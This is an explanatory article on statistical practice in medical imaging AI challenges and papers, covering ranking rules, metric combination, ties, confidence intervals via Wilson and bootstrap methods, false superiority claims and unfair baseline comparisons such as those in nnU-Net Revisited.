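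Distances have no natural worst value, so organisers have to choose one. In TriALS, every missed tumour and every false one counted as a distance of 9,001 mm, more than any distance possible in the scans. A team could therefore never improve its score by skipping a difficult tumour. But the penalty is so large that the average distance barely reflects how accurate the outlines are. The winner averaged 6,330 mm on the Egyptian cases. Real distances are tiny by comparison, so about 70% of the values in this average must be penalties.

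Suppose one program outlines tumours to within 1 mm and another to within 5 mm. The first would get the worse score if its share of missed and false tumours were just 0.05 percentage points higher. Organisers who care about boundaries could report the average boundary distance for correctly found tumours only, next to the number of missed and false ones. Readers would need both figures, because a program that finds only easy tumours can have a very small average distance.

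### Whether to prefer the mean

Maier-Hein and colleagues advise organisers to use the mean instead of the median, and to average scores before ranking, because this makes rankings more robust. When they applied the different rules to the same bootstrap samples, the winner stayed first significantly more often under the recommended rules. A likely reason is that medians and ranks discard information about how large the differences are.

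This is a tendency across 56 tasks, and a single task can differ. In the example with A and B, the mean is the least stable rule, with B keeping first place in only 67% of the bootstrap samples. By the median, A loses only if case 5 appears at least three times in the five draws, so A stays first in 94% of samples. The same is true of rank-then-aggregate.

Stability is also a weak reason for choosing a rule, because even listing the teams alphabetically would give the same winner in every sample. In the example, the median reliably selects an algorithm that fails on one scan in five, which would be a poor choice for a hospital where nobody checks the outlines.

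An unstable ranking may correctly describe the results. If two algorithms are equally good, they should swap places when the cases change. A ranking rule chosen to keep one of them ahead would only hide the tie.

It makes more sense to choose the rule to suit the challenge's aim, then use the bootstrap to check whether there are enough cases. The mean is still a sensible default, mainly because it reflects failures. If failures are the main concern, organisers can rank by the share of cases that score below an acceptable level. If a doctor will correct every outline anyway, the median may be a better measure of the program's usefulness.

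### Ranking by significance tests

Organisers can also rank an algorithm by how many others it significantly outperforms. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, describe this method and include it in challengeR, their free program for analysing competitions. It works as follows:

1. Take two algorithms and calculate the difference between their scores on each case.
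2. Order the differences by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and number them from the smallest up. Add up the numbers that belong to the first algorithm's wins. This is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and a high total is evidence that the first algorithm is better.
3. Do this for every pair, in both directions, and count each algorithm's significant wins.
4. Order the algorithms by their number of wins. Those with the same number share the better place, so two algorithms can both come first.

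In the example, A wins four cases by 0.02. These wins share the numbers 1 to 4, which add up to 10, and A's loss on case 5 gets the number 5. If each difference were equally likely to favour either algorithm, A would have a 37.5% chance of totalling 10 or more. Neither algorithm is significantly better, so A and B share first place.

With many algorithms, some comparisons will look significant by chance. Wiesenfarth and colleagues therefore suggest an adjustment such as Holm's when organisers use the tests to judge how certain a ranking is. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Five algorithms require 20 one-sided comparisons, so the smallest p-value must be 0.0025 or less to count as significant. The test cannot produce a value that low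 with fewer than nine cases, even if one algorithm does better on every case.

Significance tests and a ranking by the mean can contradict each other. Suppose A scores 0.90 on 45 cases and 0.70 on another five, while B scores 0.88 on all 50. Both have a mean of 0.88, so their order by mean would switch back and forth across bootstrap samples. Yet A is significantly better by the Wilcoxon test, with a p-value of about 0.00001, because it scores higher on 45 of the 50 cases. Maier-Hein and colleagues saw such contradictions in real tasks, in both directions, which is one reason they measured stability with the bootstrap instead of tests.

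### Reading the challengeR plots

Wiesenfarth and colleagues use two simulated competitions, each with five algorithms and 50 cases, to show that a ranking alone doesn't show how much the algorithms differ. In one, the best algorithm scores between 0.9 and 1, the next between 0.8 and 0.9, and so on. In the other, all scores are drawn at random from the same distribution, so the five algorithms should tie. Both competitions produce the same ranking from first to fifth.

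The plots in challengeR make the difference visible:

| Plot | How to read it | If the ranking is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Dot and box plot | Each dot is one case, and the box shows the median and the middle half of the scores | The boxes hardly overlap |
| Podium plot | Each line joins the algorithms' scores on one case, from best to worst, and bars show how often each algorithm took each place | Each place has mostly one colour |
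| Ranking heatmap | Each cell shows on how many cases an algorithm took a certain place | The dark cells form a diagonal |
| Line plot | Each line follows one algorithm's place across several ranking rules | The lines do not cross |
| Blob plot | A larger blob means that an algorithm took that place in more bootstrap samples | Each algorithm has one or two blobs |
| Violin plot | The shape shows Kendall's tau between the full ranking and each bootstrap ranking | The values lie close to 1 |
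| Significance map | A yellow cell marks a significant win of one algorithm over another | One side of the diagonal is yellow |

An organiser could start with the line plot, to see whether the ranking depends on the rule used, and the blob plot, to see whether it depends on the choice of cases. The podium plot helps find individual cases that decide the result, but it becomes unreadable with many algorithms or cases.

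Wiesenfarth and colleagues applied the plots to the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a 2018 competition in which 19 algorithms outlined different organs and tumours. In one task with many cases, the winner came first in every bootstrap sample. Another task had only ten cases, and most algorithms scored almost perfectly on them. The podium plot showed three cases on which the scores differed widely, and these probably had a strong effect on the ranking. The middle 95% of the fifth-placed algorithm's bootstrap ranks ranged from fourth to thirteenth.

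Wiesenfarth and colleagues ranked the algorithms by significance tests. In at least 13 bootstrap samples, the tests gave every algorithm the same result, so all 19 tied for first. They concluded that the task could not support a meaningful ranking, and warned that the bootstrap itself becomes unreliable with so few cases.

Few organisers have published this kind of information. Of 83 earlier challenges with journal papers, 27% presented only tables of final ranks or summary figures, 39% included box plots, and none used more advanced plots.

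### Combining several metrics

Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 57% of the rankings up to 2016 relied on a single metric. For the rest, organisers used ten different methods to combine several metrics. The simplest is to rank the teams on each metric and average the ranks, which avoids adding distances in millimetres to Dice scores.

TriALS used this method with eleven metrics. For each metric, Elbatel and colleagues computed one value per team from all the cases and ranked the teams by it, then averaged the ranks across metrics. They call this rank-then-aggregate. A reader who took the name to mean that they ranked the teams on each scan would misjudge how much a single failure affected the result.

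The eleven metrics measure fewer than eleven properties:

| Property | Metrics in TriALS | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Dice averaged over the scans, Dice over all scans pooled, volumetric overlap error (1 − Jaccard) | 3 |
| Distance between outlines | Average distance, root mean square distance, maximum distance | 3 |
| Volume | Relative difference in volume | 1 |
| Finding tumours | Precision (the PPV) and recall (sensitivity), each with a strict and a loose matching rule | 4 |

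Suppose team X beats team Y on all six overlap and distance metrics, and Y beats X on the other five. X's average rank is (6 × 1 + 5 × 2) / 11 = 1.45 and Y's is 1.55, so X wins. If the organisers weighted the four properties equally, the teams would tie at 1.5. X wins only because overlap and distance have three metrics each while volume has one. The penalty of 9,001 distorts the weights further, because it makes the distance and volume metrics depend mostly on how many tumours a team missed or falsely detected.

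The overlap between metrics does not seem to have decided who won TriALS on the scans with dye, since the same team came first in the bootstrap at every hospital and on every metric. It could have affected the lower places. For tumours invisible without dye, Elbatel and colleagues dropped the distance and volume metrics and the overlap error, because finding such a tumour matters more than tracing its exact boundary. Fitting the metrics to the question is good practice, although Dice still counted twice among the remaining six.

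Two metrics that measure the same property can still rank algorithms differently. Reinke and colleagues warn against ranking by both Dice and Jaccard, which always give the same order on a single case but may put different algorithms first when averaged over several. An algorithm with Dice scores of 1.0 and 0.6 has a lower mean Dice score (0.80) than one that scores 0.81 twice, but a higher mean Jaccard index (0.71 against 0.68). Organisers might mistake this difference for independent evidence.

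In IUGC, the number of metrics per task affected the overall result. The teams had to recognise the video frames that show the correct view, outline the baby's head and the mother's pubic bone, and take two measurements. Bai and colleagues gave all nine metrics equal weight. Four were for recognising the view, three for outlining and two for the measurements. The teams Ganjie and ViCBiC officially came first and second. Their average ranks can be worked out from the published mean scores:

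| | Ganjie | ViCBiC |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the view (4 metrics) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Outlining (3 metrics) | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| Measuring (2 metrics) | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Average if every metric counts equally | 2.33 | 2.89 |
| Average if every task counts equally | 2.56 | 2.50 |

Ganjie leads if each metric has the same weight, but ViCBiC leads narrowly if each task does. Ganjie came first and another team came second on all four metrics for recognising the view (accuracy, F1 score, AUROC and Matthews correlation coefficient), so using four metrics mostly gave this task more weight. The measurements, which doctors would use to follow the labour, made up only two ninths of the total.

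Bai and colleagues found that Ganjie's overall rank varied from first to third, ViCBiC's from first to fifth, and third-placed BioMedIA's from first to sixth. They also describe the order of the best methods as consistent when the test cases change, which is hard to reconcile with such wide ranges.

Organisers can avoid much of this by listing the properties they care about, choosing one metric for each, and setting the weights before they see any results. They can still publish other metrics without including them in the ranking. It also helps to recompute the ranking with each metric left out in turn.

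### When to declare a tie

A clear rule for ties is to give each algorithm a range of possible places. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, calculate this range from pairwise significance tests. An algorithm's best possible place is one plus the number of algorithms that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of algorithms minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of seven algorithms are significantly better than algorithm C and three are significantly worse, C's place is third or fourth.

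Organisers can then give first place to every algorithm whose range includes it, meaning those that no other algorithm significantly beats. In the example with five cases, A and B both range from first to second, so they would share the win. The tests should match the chosen ranking rule. If organisers rank by the mean, for example, they should test differences in the mean, because the Wilcoxon test can favour a different algorithm.

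With thousands of cases, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore test whether one algorithm is better than another by more than an indifference margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. They tried this on 15 language models answering multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable, but with a margin of two percentage points, the ranges overlapped.

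To find out how the models might rank on new subjects, Neuhof and Benjamini treated each subject as one observation. The ranges overlapped without a margin here too. Organisers of medical challenges also have to choose what counts as one observation. Counting every slice of a scan as a separate case makes a ranking look more certain than it is. Even if each patient counts as one case, the ranking is weak evidence of how the algorithms would rank at new hospitals if all the patients came from one hospital.

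A shared place does not prove that two algorithms are equally good. Wiesenfarth and colleagues point out that a difference may fail to reach significance because there are too few cases. Organisers should therefore report the size of the difference along with the tie.

Sometimes it is better to give no overall ranking. The ten-case task in the Decathlon had too little data to support a ranking. In IUGC, a different team led each of the three tasks, and the overall order depended on weights that the organisers could have set differently. Three separate rankings would have better helped a hospital choose a program for each purpose.

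Maier-Hein and colleagues go further and ask whether challenges should generally announce a winner. They worry that teams spend their time tuning algorithms to a competition's rules instead of solving the medical problem. But they recognise that competition attracts participants, especially from other fields, and suggest combining it with collaboration, as the DREAM challenges in biomedicine have done. Organisers who want to keep a prize can state in the rules that tied teams will share it.

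## Stating how uncertain a score is

Scores, like rankings, depend on the choice of test cases. A program with a mean Dice score of 0.85 on 62 patients would probably score slightly differently on another 62. Many papers put a second number after the score, as in "0.85 ± 0.02", but this number can mean at least three things.

Suppose a team tests a liver-segmentation program on 62 patients. The patients' Dice scores have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The team then trains the same network four more times from different random starting points. The five versions have mean scores of 0.84, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.86.

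| Number | What it measures | Value | With more test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across patients | How much the score differs from patient to patient | 0.15 | Stays about the same |
| Standard error of the mean | How far the average is likely to be from the average over all such patients | 0.019 | Shrinks |
| Standard deviation across training runs | How much the average changes when the team trains the network again | 0.01 | Stays about the same |

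The team could print 0.85 ± 0.15, 0.85 ± 0.02 or 0.85 ± 0.01, and each would be correct.

The spread across patients matters to a doctor who wants to know how badly the program might do on the next scan. The standard deviation describes this spread only roughly, because two standard deviations above the mean would be a Dice score of 1.15, and the maximum is 1. A plot of every case's score is better, since it also shows the failures.

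The standard error measures how uncertain the average score is for one finished program, such as a container submitted to a challenge. Variation between training runs matters more to researchers who want to show that a new training method works better. If they train each network only once, the better score may come from a lucky run. A lucky run may also make a program appear to match radiologists.

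### Why cross-validation folds are a poor substitute

Researchers with few images often use cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, five groups called folds, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until every fold has been the test set once. Many then report the standard deviation of the five scores.

The standard deviation of scores across folds or splits mixes differences between patients with differences between training runs. El Jurdi and Colliot (2022), in *How Precise Are Performance Estimates for Typical Medical Image Segmentation Tasks?*, warn against using it to calculate a standard error. The formula divides it by the square root of the number of folds or splits, which researchers can make as large as they like. For example, if repeated random splits of the same 100 patients give scores with a standard deviation of 0.03, the calculated standard error is 0.009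 after 10 splits and 0.001 after 1,000, although there are still only 100 patients.

The scores are not independent either, because the training sets overlap. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their patients. A separate test set avoids both problems, because the program is then fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the choice of test patients. About a third of the 107 segmentation experiments that El Jurdi and Colliot found in one journal's 2022 papers had no such test set.

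### Two intervals by hand

A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If researchers could repeat a study many times with new test patients and compute a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The 95% refers to this share of intervals, not to the probability that any one of them contains the true value.

Suppose a program classifies 90 of 100 patients correctly. Wilson's method gives the interval

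(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed accuracy, n is the number of patients and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, this is (0.919 ± 0.062) / 1.038, or about 83% to 94%. The interval extends further below 90% than above it, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Many textbooks give a simpler formula, the Wald interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it gives 84% to 96%. If the program had classified all 100 patients correctly, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that 100 patients are enough to rule out any future mistakes. Wilson's method would give 96% to 100%.

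For a mean Dice score, the usual formula is

mean ± 1.96 × standard deviation / √n

A mean score of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.15 across 62 patients has a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 ± 0.037, or about 0.81 to 0.89. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, found that the median test set had 62 images in segmentation papers at the 2023 MICCAI conference and 500 in classification papers. An accuracy of 90% on 500 images has an interval of about 87% to 92%.

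The Dice formula assumes that the average would follow a bell curve over repeated test sets. To check whether it works in practice, El Jurdi and Colliot trained a standard network to outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain, and tested it on 110 MRI scans. The mean Dice score was 0.807, with a standard deviation of 0.1075. The formula and the bootstrap, which needs no bell curve, both gave an interval 0.040 wide. They then used the formula to calculate the width for other test sets:

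| Test cases | Standard deviation 0.05 | 0.1075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.094 | 0.132 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.059 |
| 200 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.019 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many cases. According to a follow-up study, *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023), an interval 0.01 wide takes about 100 to 200 cases if the scores vary little, and more than 1,000 for harder tasks.

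Nearly all papers omit the confidence interval, and readers can use the table for these. If a paper also omits the standard deviation, readers can estimate it from the mean Dice score with a quadratic formula in *Confidence intervals uncovered*.

Classification needs more cases than segmentation for the same precision. Christodoulou and colleagues explain that a classified image gives only one result, right or wrong, whereas an outline combines the results for many pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, so an outline of 10,000 pixels gives far less information than 10,000 independent results. In classification, each patient scores either 0 or 1, so at 90% accuracy the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30. This is twice the 0.15 in the Dice example, so a confidence interval of the same width requires about four times as many patients.

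### The percentile bootstrap

The Dice formula applies only to a mean, and other summary figures need formulas of their own. The bootstrap works for most figures, including the median, and organisers who have already used it to check their ranking need to change very little:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the test cases, as for a ranking.
2. Calculate the figure of interest, such as the mean, the median or the AUROC, on this new set.
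3. Repeat both steps many times. SciPy, a widely used Python library, does so 9,999 times by default.
4. Sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, which here means from the 250th value to the 9,750th.

Algorithm A from the ranking example scored 0.90 on four scans and 0.40 on the fifth, for a mean of 0.80. The bootstrap mean is 0.90 when a draw omits the fifth scan, and falls by 0.10 for each time that scan appears. The scan appears three or more times in about 6% of draws and four or more times in under 1%, so the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.90.

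The calculation takes an ordinary laptop about 5 seconds for accuracy and 23 seconds for the AUROC, with 1,000 images and 9,999 repetitions.

### Testing the intervals

In January 2026, a French and German team published the first large study of how well such intervals work in medical imaging. The researchers judged each method by the *coverage* of its intervals, which is the share that contain the true value, and by their *width*. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Width matters because an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the true Dice score but would be useless.

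Measuring coverage requires knowing the true value, which is unknown for real patients. The researchers therefore built artificial populations from real results. They used 12 segmentation tasks from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon and 12 classification tasks, ranging from skin lesions to chest X-rays. Each problem type had 19 trained models, giving 228 combinations of model and task per type.

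For each segmentation combination, they fitted a smooth curve to the real scores and treated it as the whole population, so they knew its true mean and median. They drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size, from 10 to 250 cases, calculated an interval from each set and counted how many intervals contained the true value. For classification they did the same with the models' raw outputs, using up to 1,000 or 5,000 cases for some metrics. Standard curves such as the bell curve fitted many of the real results badly, so simulations based on those curves would have been misleading.

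The study had five main findings.

*The number of cases needed varies widely.* For an interval 0.05 wide, a typical combination needed about 250 cases for the mean Dice score, about 1,000 for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for the AUROC. A quarter of the segmentation combinations needed fewer than 50 because their Dice scores varied little.

The number of cases needed depends on the metric. To reach a coverage of 92.5%, a typical combination needed about 25 cases for the mean Dice score but 75 for the average distance between outlines. A few very bad cases can skew the distribution of distances far to one side. Such skewness explained about 48% of the differences in how fast coverage improved with more cases.

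*Averaging over classes takes more data.* In macro-averaging, researchers calculate a metric for each class and average the results, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. In micro-averaging, they pool all the answers. Accuracy, a micro-average, reached a coverage of about 94% with 50 cases, while balanced accuracy, a macro-average, needed about three times as many.

One of the datasets has 127 test images of skin lesions in five classes, with only 6 in the smallest. One more mistake in that class lowers accuracy by 0.8 percentage points but balanced accuracy by 3.3. This doesn't make accuracy the better choice, because it can hide poor results on rare diseases. Organisers who use macro-averages such as balanced accuracy should collect more images of the rare classes.

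Researchers typically need about 250 cases for classification and 50 for segmentation to get a confidence interval 0.1 wide. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, also improved more slowly for classification, but only with macro-averaging.

In a comparison of three kinds of bootstrap, the percentile bootstrap was the most reliable across settings. The basic bootstrap, which mirrors the percentile interval around the observed value, was almost always the worst. For algorithm A, it turns the percentile interval of 0.60 to 0.90 into 0.70 to 1.00, although none of the five scores was above 0.90.

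The third kind, the *BCa* bootstrap, corrects for bias and skewness by adjusting the percentiles it uses. It had the best coverage of the three for the mean but failed for the median, where its coverage got worse as the test set grew. To estimate the correction, BCa leaves out one case at a time and recalculates the result. With an even number of cases, the recalculated medians can take only two values, however large the test set is, and that is too few for a sensible correction. If the middle scores are equal, the calculation divides zero by zero. BCa is the default in SciPy, so researchers who report a median should select another method.

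Formulas did better than the bootstrap on very small test sets. The *t interval* is the Dice formula above with a multiplier larger than 1.96, such as 2.26 for 10 cases. With 10 cases, its typical coverage for the mean Dice score was 92.5%, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. For accuracy on 10 cases, Wilson's method came close to 95%, while the percentile bootstrap reached 91% and BCa 88%. By 50 cases, these advantages had mostly disappeared. Ten cases are too few whichever method is used, because the intervals were about 0.2 wide for segmentation and 0.5 for classification.

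The researchers also tried methods that guarantee at least 95% coverage for any metric with fixed limits. The best-known method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, typically gave intervals over three times as wide. For the example with 62 patients, it gives an interval of 0.68 to 1.00 instead of 0.81 to 0.89.

### When coverage collapses

A few combinations had very poor coverage. In segmentation, the researchers often traced this to outliers. Suppose a program scores 0.90 on 90% of patients and 0.40 on the other 10%, so its true mean is 0.85. A test set of 10 patients has a 35% chance of including none of the low-scoring patients. Every score is then 0.90, and both the t interval and the bootstrap give a range from 0.90 to 0.90. With 50 patients, the chance of including no low-scoring patients falls to 0.5%.

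Confidence intervals for accuracy had the worst coverage on a skin cancer dataset in which 98% of the images belong to one class. For seven models with an accuracy of about 98%, the percentile bootstrap had a coverage of only 57% to 69% on test sets of 50 images. The high accuracy itself explains most of this low coverage, although the researchers attribute it to class imbalance. A program that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 images, and the bootstrap interval is then 100% to 100%. In that case, Wilson's method gives an interval of 93% to 100%, which includes the true value.

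### Choosing a method

The researchers turned their results into a decision tree. Users start with the type of problem, then specify how they combine the classes, which metric they use and how many cases they have. The branches lead to suitable interval methods. The study's results support these choices:

| Figure to report | Very few cases | 50 cases or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a segmentation metric | t interval | BCa or percentile bootstrap |
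| Median of a segmentation metric | Percentile bootstrap | Percentile bootstrap |
| Accuracy | Wilson | Wilson; percentile bootstrap if accuracy is not close to 0% or 100% |
| AUROC, micro-averaged | BCa bootstrap | BCa or percentile bootstrap |

Macro-averaged average precision is an exception, because the basic bootstrap did better on it than the other two methods. The researchers suspect a bias in how this metric is usually calculated, but that would not explain why micro-averaging did not show the same problem.

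The tree is based on ratings that counted a method as safe if its median coverage was at least 92% and its worst-case coverage at least 90%, both below the nominal 95%. The "worst case" was the lower whisker of a box plot, which leaves out extreme values, including the failures described above. A method can therefore get the best rating and still fail badly on an unusual dataset. The paper describes the tree as less than a full guideline, and it does not cover detection or registration.

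### What an interval leaves out

Like the bootstrap of a ranking, a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from sampling patients from the same population. If all 62 patients in the Dice example came from one hospital, the interval of 0.81 to 0.89 does not show what the average would be at another. Similarly, no interval around the TriALS winner's score on scans with contrast agent could have predicted the winner's much lower score on scans without it.

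Testing at several hospitals helps, but a bootstrap over hospitals needs many hospitals. With three, resampling can produce only ten different combinations. Organisers with so few should report each hospital's score and interval separately.

An interval also does not correct a biased score, whether the bias comes from leakage or from errors that all the annotators share.

The formulas and the ordinary bootstrap assume that the cases are independent, but images from the same patient are not. Suppose a test set has 200 images, 10 from each of 20 patients, with a mean Dice score of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15. If researchers treat the images as 200 separate cases, the interval is 0.83 to 0.87. If each patient's images all have the same score, the test set has only 20 independent observations, and the interval should be about 0.78 to 0.92. Most datasets fall between these extremes.

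The remedy is to resample patients instead of images. In step 1 of the bootstrap, researchers draw 20 patients with replacement and include all 10 of a patient's images each time they draw that patient. The other steps stay the same. The January 2026 study did not test this version, so its coverage figures apply only to test sets with independent cases. With 20 patients, the bootstrap interval will probably be somewhat too narrow, however many images each patient has.

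## Showing that a new method is better

A paper on a new algorithm usually contains a table of scores with the highest one in bold. Christodoulou and colleagues studied such tables in 347 papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference, 126 on classification and 221 on segmentation. Over 80% of the papers included a claim that the new method beat the state of the art, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers included a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was 0.01 in both accuracy and Dice score.

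Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the probability of a false claim, which is the probability that the second-ranked method is actually at least as good as the first. They needed scores for at least two methods and a separate test set of known size, which only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers provided. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of these classification papers and 53% of these segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

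If the estimates are right, the expected share of false claims is between 19% and 38% for classification and between 9% and 23% for segmentation. The classification share is well below 86% because the 86% includes papers whose claims are probably true, such as a paper with a 6% probability of a false claim. That probability cannot exceed 50% for any paper, because the first-ranked method did score higher.

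### Calculating the probability of a false claim

Suppose a new method A has a mean Dice score of 0.86 on 62 patients, and an older method B has 0.85. Both have a standard deviation of 0.15 across patients.

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each case. The average of these differences is A's lead, d = 0.01.
2. Work out how much the differences vary. Their standard deviation is √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B), where s_A and s_B are the two methods' standard deviations and r is the correlation between their scores. With r = 0.67, this is 0.122.
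3. Divide by the square root of the number of cases, n, to get the standard error of the lead: 0.122 / √62 = 0.0155.
4. Assume that the scores follow a bell curve and that every true difference was equally plausible before the test. The true difference then follows a Student distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, centred on the observed lead. The probability of a false claim is the part of this distribution that lies at or below zero.

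In symbols,

P(false claim) = T(−d × √n / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × r × s_A × s_B))

where T is the Student distribution function with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, −0.01 / 0.0155 is −0.65, and T gives 26%. Getting below 5% with the same lead takes about 400 cases. Christodoulou and colleagues put the requirement at ten times the median test set of 62, probably because Dice scores in the papers varied more than in this example.

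A comparison of two classification methods depends only on the images that exactly one of them classifies correctly. Suppose method A classifies 75% of 500 images correctly, method B classifies 74% correctly, and both are right on 67%. A alone is then right on 40 images and B alone on 35. If each of these 75 images were equally likely to favour either method, A would often lead by at least this much, and the probability of a false claim is 28%. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, that probability falls to about 5%.

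*Claims Reloaded*, an online tool from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), does both calculations. Researchers can upload their score for every case, and reviewers can type in the numbers from a manuscript.

### Why the correlation matters

Two methods tested on the same patients tend to score low on the same scans. Suppose method B scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 on three patients, and method A scores 0.91, 0.71 and 0.51. A leads by 0.01 every time, so the wide variation between patients is no reason to doubt its lead. If A had scored 0.51, 0.71 and 0.91, its average lead would be the same but would depend entirely on the third patient.

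The table shows how the correlation changes the result in the example with 62 patients.

| Correlation between A and B | Probability of a false claim | Cases needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | About 1,220 |
| 0.44 | 31% | About 680 |
| 0.67 | 26% | About 400 |
| 0.82 | 19% | About 220 |
| 0.90 | 12% | About 120 |

The first row of the table applies to researchers who copy an older method's score from a paper that used different patients. They can move to a later row by running the older method on their own test cases.

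### How far to trust the estimates

Papers rarely report every number the formula requires. Only five of the segmentation papers gave a standard deviation on an independent test set, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the missing ones from the mean Dice scores. They took the correlation from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, where the median correlation between pairs of the 19 algorithms was 0.67 (interquartile range 0.44 to 0.82). When they repeated the analysis with correlations of 0.44 and 0.82, and with higher and lower standard deviations, many papers still had a high probability of a false claim.

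These checks do not show whether a correlation of 0.67 is realistic for a typical paper. The Decathlon's algorithms came from different teams, whereas many papers compare a known network with a version that has one added component. Two versions that similar may well have a correlation of 0.9, in which case the study overstates the risk for them.

The flat prior, the assumption that all true differences were equally plausible beforehand, probably errs in the other direction. Under it, a lead of 0.30 is as plausible as one of 0.003, although few new methods improve on the old ones by much. If true differences instead follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the probability in the example rises from 26% to 36%, and with 400 cases it rises from 5% to 8%. A researcher with good reasons to expect an improvement could use a prior centred above zero, but would have to justify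 it.

With the flat prior, the segmentation formula gives the same number as the one-sided p-value of a paired t-test, but the two have different meanings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a lead at least this large if the methods were equally good.

The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test patients. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the variation between training runs by increasing the squared standard error by δ_A² + δ_B², where each δ is the standard deviation of a method's score over repeated training. Earlier studies had found values from 0.002 to 0.024, and they used 0.01. In the example with 62 patients, this raises the probability from 26% to 32%. Even an unlimited number of test cases could not bring it below 24%, because the lead might come from one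 lucky training run. The researchers would have to train each method at least six times and average the scores.

Sanchez and colleagues warn that this may be too pessimistic for large test sets, since the studies they drew on had at most 188 test cases. But with little training data, the variation can be much larger than they assumed. In *nnFoundation* (2026), a comparison of pretrained networks for 3D scans, one network trained on ten cases had Dice scores of 0.389, 0.456 and 0.486 in three trials on the same data set. The confidence interval around each score was less than 0.03 wide.

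### Unequal comparisons

A new method can really perform better than older ones for reasons unrelated to its new idea. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) describes common ways this happens in 3D segmentation. It starts from nnU-Net, released in 2018, which uses a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image in steps and then rebuilds it at full size. Convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring pixels. Researchers had since claimed better results with Transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly, and with Mamba, a newer design that processes the image as a long sequence.

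Some of these researchers gave their own method advantages that the baseline (the older method used for comparison) lacked, such as more training data, pretraining, a larger computing budget, or an ensemble of 20 networks whose outputs they averaged. Others compared their method with a U-Net that they had configured by hand, possibly badly. Many used few data sets (the median was three) or reported results for only some of the structures in them.

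To test the claims more fairly, Isensee and colleagues trained 19 configurations on six data sets, each on one graphics processor (GPU) with 40 GB of memory. They used five-fold cross-validation with the same folds throughout. All four Transformer networks scored below the original nnU-Net on five of the six data sets. On the sixth, a set of heart scans, two of the four scored higher.

The clearest example of a misattributed improvement was U-Mamba, a U-Net with added Mamba layers. It also had residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and the original nnU-Net did not. Isensee and colleagues ran the missing *ablation*, an experiment in which researchers remove one component and leave everything else unchanged. Averaging their published scores over the six data sets gives:

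| Network | Residual connections | Mamba layers | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | No | None | 0.868 |
| U-Mamba without Mamba | Yes | None | 0.871 |
| U-Mamba, first version | Yes | At the narrowest point | 0.871 |
| U-Mamba, second version | Yes | Throughout the first half | 0.866 |

The second row shows that the network does just as well without Mamba. A paper that compared only the first and third rows could wrongly credit Mamba with a small improvement.

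Unequal computing power can also make comparisons misleading. Auto3DSeg, a rival program, initially scored 0.837 on one fold of a kidney tumour data set, compared with 0.863 for the original nnU-Net. It reached 0.878 with eight GPUs, larger image sections and longer training. However, this took about 247 GPU hours, compared with 9 for nnU-Net. An nnU-Net with residual connections scored 0.879 in 11 hours.

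Even the resolution at which a program processes the scans can affect its score more than the choice of network. MedNeXt, a modern convolutional network, beat a large nnU-Net on the heart scans by 0.927 to 0.917. When Isensee and colleagues set nnU-Net to the same 1 mm resolution as MedNeXt, it scored 0.926.

They also measured how well each data set separates good methods from bad ones by dividing the standard deviation between methods by the standard deviation between folds for the same method. A ratio below 1 suggests that random variation outweighs the differences between methods.

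| Data set | Cases | All 19 configurations | Without Auto3DSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 30 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 131 | 1.32 | 0.63 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 1,251 | 1.27 | 0.53 |
| ACDC (heart) | 200 | 3.57 | 1.02 |
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 489 | 4.35 | 1.63 |
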